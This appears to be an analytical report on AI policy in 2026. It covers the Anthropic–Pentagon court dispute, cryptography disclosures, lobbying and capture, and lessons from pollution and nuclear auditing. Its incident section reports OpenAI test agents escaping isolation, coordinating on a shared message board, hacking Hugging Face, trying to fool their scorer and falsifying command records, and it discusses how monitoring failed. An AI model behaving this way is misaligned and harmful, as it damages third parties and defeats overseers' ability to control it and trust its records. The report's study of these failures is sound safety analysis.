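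The Pentagon did have a practical worry about relying on Claude. Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Emil Michael, an under secretary, also wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

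A commander has good reason to avoid a tool that might refuse an order in the middle of an operation, and many people would rather have an elected government than a company decide which lawful military uses are acceptable. These are mainly reasons to choose another supplier, and they don't explain why the Pentagon needed a label that also affected what its contractors could use.

### Two laws and two courts

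The government relied on two procurement laws, and Congress requires challenges under one of them to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, Anthropic therefore had to sue in two places. It won in San Francisco and lost in Washington.

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, with Karen Henderson dissenting |
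| Law | A narrower law protecting the defence supply chain | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Did the law allow the designation? | No | Yes, and a supplier needs no bad motive to be a risk |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against a critic | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | The Pentagon could give it that chance afterwards |
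| Result | Blocked permanently | Upheld |

The two results are compatible as readings of different laws. The Washington judges wrote that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower one. They disagreed with her more seriously about why the government acted. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Lin thought that a real fear of sabotage didn't fit with the Pentagon's continued pursuit of work with Anthropic after calling it a risk. The Washington majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that it hadn't caused the exclusion.

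The Washington case depended largely on the meaning of the word "manipulate". Congress defined a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone will sabotage a product, or otherwise manipulate it, to deny or disrupt its function. The majority held that Anthropic's restrictions fit this definition even if its intentions were noble, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic replied that it could not switch Claude off remotely. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version's behaviour through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

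Henderson thought that nearby words such as "sabotage" limited "manipulate" to deliberate subversion and deceit. A contractor that openly enforces the limits in its contract does neither. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to different threats. Henderson's reading seems more natural, since a buyer can plan around a restriction it knows about in advance but not around sabotage.

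The label that the Washington court upheld remains in force. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. MeriTalk reports that Lin's ruling in San Francisco left the Pentagon free to choose a supplier other than Anthropic by lawful means.

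### What the dispute means for a company with a limit

Anthropic kept its two limits even though doing so was very expensive. This is some of the best available evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes keep a voluntary promise under pressure. Anthropic may also have benefited from refusing, for example by gaining the loyalty of staff and customers who shared its concerns. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

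On the day Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic published the version of its safety policy that dropped its pause commitment. The two events show that a company can hold firm on one promise while loosening another, though the shared date isn't evidence that one caused the other. The limits on military use were short and specific, and giving them up would have meant signing a closely watched contract. The pause commitment was about a future situation, and Anthropic could rewrite it without anyone's agreement.

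The Washington ruling could also affect limits unrelated to war. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse detailed questions about dangerous viruses, and a military laboratory wants the answers for vaccine research. On the majority's reading, the developer has arguably manipulated the product to deny a function. Hegseth would still have to determine in writing that excluding the model was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. But this requirement may not protect a developer much, because the majority let him make a "clean break" with Anthropic without examining each use of Claude.

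Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Even if no secretary uses the power again, a company negotiating with the Pentagon now has to consider that it could be blacklisted for saying no.

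Checking whether a customer respects a limit has also become riskier. A company can't know whether the military is using its model for surveillance unless it asks questions, and Michael cited an executive's questions as a reason to distrust Anthropic. A contract could reduce this risk by specifying what the company may ask, who will answer, and that the model will keep working while the two sides resolve a disagreement. That last term would also have addressed much of the Pentagon's stated worry.

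### Rules on military use since 2024

Anthropic's refusal stood out because other leading developers had been relaxing their rules on military work. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. In November 2024 Meta exempted American defence agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use of its Llama models. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

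These changes don't necessarily make AI more dangerous. Armed forces also use AI for translation, logistics and defence against cyberattacks, and a ban on all military use would rule these out. But a company can allow these uses and still prohibit a few others, as Anthropic did. Google's pledge was one of the clearest promises any developer had made about the use of its technology, and Google removed it after seven years.

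### The cryptography disclosures

Later in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses, which only they had known about, to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December.

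On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA also issued its own notice, calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements. They could both be true if the danger is serious but will take time to arrive.

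In their joint statement, the companies wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the government's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, and planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

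Accounts of what the government asked for in return differ. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also described an effort by the agency to slow AI down. The NSA responded to these reports by denying that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

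The joint statement doesn't mention a request. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This suggests the companies didn't want a long pause, but it doesn't show whether they agreed to a short one.

The disclosures are a good example of sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments, as the 2023 White House commitments asked. They probably gave defenders a head start. The companies also had strong reasons of their own to report the weaknesses, since their own systems needed protection and they would have faced fierce criticism if an attacker had found the flaws first.

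Secrecy about the methods is easy to justify, because a published attack could help criminals before banks and hospitals have replaced their systems. Anthropic had been more open when less was at stake. In July it published two cryptographic attacks, neither of which affected any system in use, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

Permanent secrecy about how the government and the companies dealt with each other is harder to justify. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly" but won't publish exact discovery timelines, so outsiders can't check. VandeHei's article compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so it might want to keep some weaknesses secret for longer than defenders would like. Its public call for a quick move to new cryptography is evidence that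 it put defence first here. Once most systems have moved, the government could publish the dates of the reports and any request to pause without helping attackers.

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded its model as a danger to national security. Yet the NSA relied on Anthropic to report a national security danger. Anthropic's cooperation shows that a company can keep warning the government during a bitter dispute with it, though a less committed company might have become more reluctant to volunteer bad news.

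### Donations and lobbying

Election filings and public announcements provide figures for some of the largest political gifts by AI companies and their executives up to early 2026.

| Donor | Amount | Recipient | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, who runs xAI | More than $250 million | Groups supporting Trump and other Republicans | 2024 election |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | $1 million | Trump's inaugural fund | Winter 2024–25 |
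| Amazon, Google and Meta | $1 million each | Trump's inaugural fund | Winter 2024–25 |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna | $25 million | MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump | 2025 |
| Anthropic | $20 million | Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards | February 2026 |

Companies also pay lobbyists to argue their case to officials and members of Congress. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. These sums are much smaller than the three largest gifts in the table.

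The figures don't show that anyone bought a decision. A donor may support a politician who already agrees with them, and a company may lobby for stricter rules as well as looser ones. Brockman's gift also didn't prevent the government from asking OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did so in June 2026.

The government treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI that month, making Anthropic withdraw two models. The administration had also attacked Anthropic as a liberal-leaning company that wanted to dictate military policy, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. Political hostility could explain the harsher treatment, but so could differences between the models' safeguards.

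### Regulatory capture and the case for close contact

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the officials who oversee it to serve its interests at the public's expense. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss have proposed that anyone alleging capture should say what policy would have served the public, show that the actual policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended and caused the change. Friendly meetings, donations and a weak rule would not meet this test, even together.

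The White House Accord's terms are easy for the companies to accept, as we would expect if they had captured the government. But an administration that opposed regulation for its own reasons might have written the same terms without any pressure, so the terms alone don't establish capture. The unpublished testing framework could provide better evidence, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. If the final version dropped a requirement that the government's own experts wanted, and a company had asked for that change without giving a good safety reason, that would be evidence of capture. If the companies' comments mainly corrected technical mistakes, that would be evidence against it.

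In the Pentagon dispute, the government used its power to make a company give up its own limits, which is nearly the opposite of capture. To oversee AI companies well, a government therefore needs some independence from its own interests as a buyer, as well as independence from industry.

Defenders of close contact reply that a government can't oversee a technology it doesn't understand. Most people who understand frontier models work for the developers or used to, so a rule against hiring them would leave government testers with little expertise. Early access has also let these testers find flaws that companies then fixed. In the cryptography case, a regulator without close contact with the companies might have learned of the weaknesses only after an attack.

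This reply makes a convincing case for contact between specialists, but not for letting the same officials buy a company's models, judge their safety and decide whether to punish it. A government could keep these jobs in separate offices, give the testers a fixed term and a protected budget, and publish a log of their meetings with companies, while still letting them talk to developers every day. The White House instead removed a former Anthropic researcher as CAISI's director after four days, so the agency lost his expertise and its next director had reason to wonder how secure the job was.

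## How safeguards performed in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators all published detailed accounts, so readers can compare OpenAI's written safeguards with what happened.

### From the first note to the break-in

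The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some were probably impossible. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and didn't intend to release, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

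OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. But the agents could all download software from a shared server inside the company, and they found ways to use that server to leave each other messages and get online. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | During training, left notes for each other on the server, then reached the internet through it | An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May |
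| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the server | A security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, and they advised that it didn't need to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI found the break-in, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Got online again, set up a new message board and found exposed Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI didn't detect this |
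| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut them out |
| 16–17 July | Kept attacking OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | A second security tool alert led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected the two incidents, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

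The alert on 27 June was the best chance to prevent the attack. The monitoring tool worked, and the on-call staff realized that agents were using the server as a message board, but they let the test continue. When the server failed a week later, the leaders handling the problem didn't know about the message board, although other people at OpenAI had seen it in May and June.

OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have" instead. Neither the blog post nor the technical report's table of key events includes the June alert.

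The July alert didn't stop the agents quickly either. It came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began shutting down the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets and took over one of the machines that ran the test environment.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a testing application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and used someone's account on another service, which OpenAI doesn't name. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). But it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, and it reported the attack to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

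Safety filters hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the attack, while OpenAI's own filters were off for the agents carrying it out. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face said the blocked requests weren't an argument against such filters.

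OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible for the attack. It asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected, and found out that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). This was nine days after the break-in began.

### The protections that were off

OpenAI had good reason to switch off its cyber filters, since it was testing the limits of what its models could do. The agents also ran without the standing instructions OpenAI gives its public models and without the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions in its coding product.

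The lack of monitoring is harder to justify. OpenAI already monitored models' chains of thought in many training runs and in most of its internal coding agents, but not in these tests. A monitor that only alerts staff doesn't make a model worse at hacking, so OpenAI could have monitored the agents while still measuring their full ability.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that in ExploitGym, the instructions and software around its public models could make attacks on surrounding systems more than 100 times rarer. On 1 September, OpenAI said it believed the safeguards on its public models at the time would have prevented the incident.

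This claim is plausible, but OpenAI had already studied the attack and used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. Their success on the same records therefore doesn't show how well they would catch something new. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the test. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, which directly addresses the June mistake. It is also working on automatic shutdowns for cases where nobody responds.

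### What METR could and couldn't investigate

OpenAI let METR examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also talked with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, though it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

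OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit for METR, with about 285 selected transcripts. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it a much fuller set. This is good evidence that OpenAI wanted METR to understand what the agents had done.

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the public had until then heard of only one or two agents. Of the agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but continued because others were taking part or because they wanted to help the group. METR's search found at most six agents that considered warning a human, and none of them did.

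OpenAI's and METR's accounts agree on the main events but differ on two points. The first is the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report emphasises that they were trying to steal solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many already had the hidden code but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's blog post describes this mistaken belief too, so the accounts differ partly in emphasis. The difference still affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions better wouldn't stop an agent that is trying to deceive the scorer.

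OpenAI's and METR's accounts also differ on whether the records can be trusted. OpenAI wrote that it had observed attempts to manipulate the record of an agent's actions, but that none had affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent had made a command appear to do something it hadn't done. OpenAI may have meant different logs, but neither account explains the discrepancy. The cases METR found were small experiments, and setting them up left visible traces. Still, OpenAI should explain which account is right, because it now relies more heavily on monitors that read these records.

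METR's independence had limits. OpenAI chose which dates METR could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR wrote that the report noted every removal that was important to its conclusions. It also disclosed that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced its editing, though it stood by its findings. METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, and couldn't rule out that the model was misleading it about an attack in which other copies of the model had taken part.

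The biggest gap is that the two sides agreed METR wouldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal response or its plans to prevent another incident. So METR didn't examine the decision to let the test continue on 27 June, which OpenAI's technical report covers in one sentence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, was much more impressed by METR's report than by OpenAI's. He criticised OpenAI's report for its lack of reflection on decision-making and safety culture, which METR had no mandate to cover.

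### Did OpenAI break its framework?

GPT-5.6 Sol counted as "High" rather than "Critical" for cyber abilities under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, so OpenAI needed safeguards against severe harm before releasing the model but not while developing it. In its two August accounts, OpenAI did not give a level for the research model, which was about the same size.

There may be an exception for internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 text, concludes that a model rated High for cyber abilities "probably" also needs safeguards against misaligned behaviour if OpenAI deploys it internally on a large scale. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which is certainly a large scale. But a test may not count as deployment, and only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model.

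| What went wrong | What the framework required at High | Was it a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| The cyber filters were off | Safeguards against misuse before release | No, because this was an internal test |
| Nobody monitored the agents' reasoning | Probably safeguards against misaligned behaviour in large-scale internal deployment | Unclear, because a test may not count as deployment |
| The agents escaped from isolation | Security controls | Unclear, because OpenAI had controls but they were too weak |
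| Staff let the test continue in June | The rules for High models concern safeguards, not when to stop a test | No clear rule to break |

OpenAI's agents hacked another company, but it is still hard to identify a promise that OpenAI clearly broke. Most of the requirements in its Preparedness Framework applied at release, and the danger came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The same analyst wrote in 2025 that the framework generally didn't specify how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, so it "isn't much of a commitment" (*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*).

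OpenAI has since accepted that it needs more than the framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI would monitor every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model can use tools during tests or reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts). This requirement depends on a model's capabilities, not on whether customers will ever use it, and would have covered the July tests. OpenAI also promised to revise the framework, but until the framework includes the monitoring requirement, the company can relax the requirement without changing any published policy.

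### Failures at other companies and testers

OpenAI wasn't the only developer whose agents attacked outsiders. In early August 2026, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that an independent testing company had set up the test incorrectly and the model got onto the internet. Anthropic has reported agents escaping from their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions during UK AISI's own cyber tests.

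The cases at Meta and UK AISI show a risk in outside testing, which many voluntary commitments call for. A developer can secure its own test environment and then give the same model to a tester whose environment is less secure. OpenAI responded by promising to recommend security controls to its testing partners. A stronger promise would be to withhold a dangerous model from any tester, including a government one, that hasn't put those controls in place.

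More capable agents will also make old test environments less safe, even if nobody changes them. The server that OpenAI's agents exploited had flaws that its developer didn't know about. So a company needs to attack its own barriers with each new model before it runs a dangerous test. OpenAI now says it is building tools to do this regularly.

### When OpenAI slowed down

Other evidence suggests that safeguards and promises did some good. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was about to finish. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called this possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing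 work on its own model because of cyber risks. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

On 18 August OpenAI revealed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

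Fortune (2026) describes the framework's rule for Critical models as a commitment to pause development until the company has worked out further safeguards. OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level, more than three weeks before concluding that it had. The pause in Astra work that didn't meet the new requirements is therefore some of the best evidence that a frontier safety framework changed what a company did.

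It is less clear that the framework caused the two-week pause in training. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but on 1 September it wrote that it had paused training after the incident to make its systems more secure. Both the incident and the rule gave OpenAI a reason to stop. Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment in February but still paused some training that summer after its own agents' break-ins, which suggests that a serious incident can prompt a pause even without a rule.

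OpenAI said the slowdown caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and moved staff to security and safety work, but it didn't say how much money this cost. It estimated that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run it. If a set of tests normally costs $10 million to run, monitoring would add about $2 million. A company under pressure from rivals will be tempted to skip monitoring on tests that seem harmless, as the ExploitGym runs apparently did.

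It is also unclear how much Astra's release was delayed, because OpenAI hadn't announced a date. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that the length of a pause matters less than whether developers give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which quotes her, adds that market pressure will partly determine how long such pauses last.

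OpenAI tested whether Astra would repeat the July attack by giving models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, took the opportunity in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement on the problem OpenAI knew about. But Astra still attacked outside software projects in UK AISI's simulations, so a good result on a test modelled on the last incident doesn't rule out a different kind of incident.

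In September OpenAI went further and cancelled another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own tests. The framework can require OpenAI to hold a model back, but the company can still fix that model and release it later, an option it gave up by cancelling Astra.

### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

In the Hugging Face attack, METR counted about 700 attackers among "tens of thousands" of agents. That is 3.5% if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 0.8% if it launched 90,000. Neither figure is the chance that an agent goes wrong, because the agents influenced each other. Most of the attackers joined after finding a message board that one agent had started, so the attack can be counted as one failure or as 700, depending on the purpose. There might have been no attack if OpenAI had kept the agents apart, or thousands of attackers if more of them had found the board.

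Comparing companies is even harder, because those that monitor more closely find more incidents. Suppose two developers each have ten serious incidents in a year. One monitors nearly everything and reports nine, while the other monitors very little and reports one. The first will look nine times as dangerous. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Logs would help most if companies also recorded how many agents they ran, for how long, and with which safeguards, because nobody can calculate an incident rate without that information.

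Incidents also can't show what would have happened if companies had promised nothing. Voluntary commitments include testing for dangerous abilities, and the Hugging Face attack happened during one of those tests. Without the promise, OpenAI might have run fewer tests and avoided this attack, but it might also have released a model without knowing how well the model could hack. Skipping the tests wouldn't have removed the problem, because the agents had already started leaving notes and getting online during ordinary training in May.

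It is easier to measure whether a particular safeguard works. A developer can run the same tasks many times in a sealed simulation, with the safeguard on in half the runs and off in the rest, and compare the results. OpenAI produced evidence of this kind when it found that the instructions and software used with its public models made attacks over 100 times rarer. So far, this finding rests on preliminary experiments that OpenAI designed and ran itself. An outside tester could repeat them on tasks OpenAI hasn't seen.

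## Evidence from auditing and self-regulation in other industries

Researchers ran a controlled experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat to test whether pollution auditors were telling the truth, and what changed when factories no longer hired and paid them. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on the auditors of AI companies.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an audit every year. The factory normally chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. An auditor can serve the same factory for at most three years in a row and can lose its licence for false reports. But factories were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit that cost around 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile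 plant, so some auditors were probably making up their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, chosen at random, they changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
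2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Staff from engineering colleges came back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors, who reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particles in smoke. The colleges' measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

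The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more honestly at the factories that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come from more honest firms volunteering for the trial.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution themselves. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with the new arrangement (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). This difference is modest, and part of it comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

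The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories cleaned up and those slightly over the limit did not. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits changed what a factory did mainly where a bad result was likely to be expensive, as the keep-or-break condition would predict.

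Duflo and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory in the group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The trial lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to collude with the people rechecking them. The researchers tentatively estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefit at $7,300.

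### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker checks. Its main trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but didn't specify by how much, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and one of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the programme's first decade, the association expelled nobody for falling short.

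*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with the rest of the industry, using emissions reports that 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, had to file with the government from 1987 to 1996. It weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same line of business.

Dirtier companies were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, and members improved no faster than non-members. In some of King and Lenox's analyses, members improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme had done harm. Meanwhile, the industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half, so a member could have truthfully advertised a large improvement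 even if Responsible Care had contributed nothing to it. This is why the comparison with non-members matters.

Later studies of the programme found mixed effects. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants up to 2001 and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants per year, or 69%. Matching members with similar non-members instead gives a reduction of only 0.66, or roughly 15% from the same starting point.

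The findings on pollution and accidents could both be right. An accident can injure a company's own staff and stop production, while neighbours bear much of the harm from routine emissions. A programme that mostly shares good practice may help companies act in their own interest without making them do things that mainly benefit others.

From 2005 the association required members to get independent certification, but this doesn't seem to have helped. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

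One likely reason outside checks worked in Gujarat but not here is that Gujarat's auditors measured pollution, while the chemical industry's certifiers checked management systems. The industry had by then replaced its codes with what it called "a modernized management system", according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), and a company can have excellent procedures for managing waste and still produce a lot of it. The companies presumably also hired their own certifiers, since Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which the audited party doesn't choose and pay its auditor.

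Responsible Care may have done more for the chemical industry's reputation than for its environmental performance. After Bhopal, an accident at one chemical company did more damage to others than before. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that this spillover shrank once the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Careful companies benefit from this because they suffer less for a rival's mistakes. But if members weren't becoming cleaner any faster, the programme may also have eased the public pressure that was making the whole industry improve.

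Promises to self-regulate also seem to work best at companies that already had good compliance records. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short studied facilities that had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Those with clean records later had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, but they found no such evidence for facilities with worse records. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) reports that organisations with poor records were less likely to follow through at all. Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* summarises another of their results, that regulators get companies to keep such promises more by watching them than by threatening them.

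### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. INPO monitors operating data continuously and inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other plants. Ho Nieh, who chairs the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), called the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

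An INPO inspection ends with a numerical grade and a briefing for the company's chief executive. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists the grades, pressure from the rest of the industry and the effect on insurance rates among the reasons members respond. INPO keeps its assessments confidential, which encourages plants to be open with it.

INPO's members have unusually strong reasons to care about each other's safety. An accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them, and US liability law makes plant owners share the cost of a large accident. Jack Devanney, a fierce critic of the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

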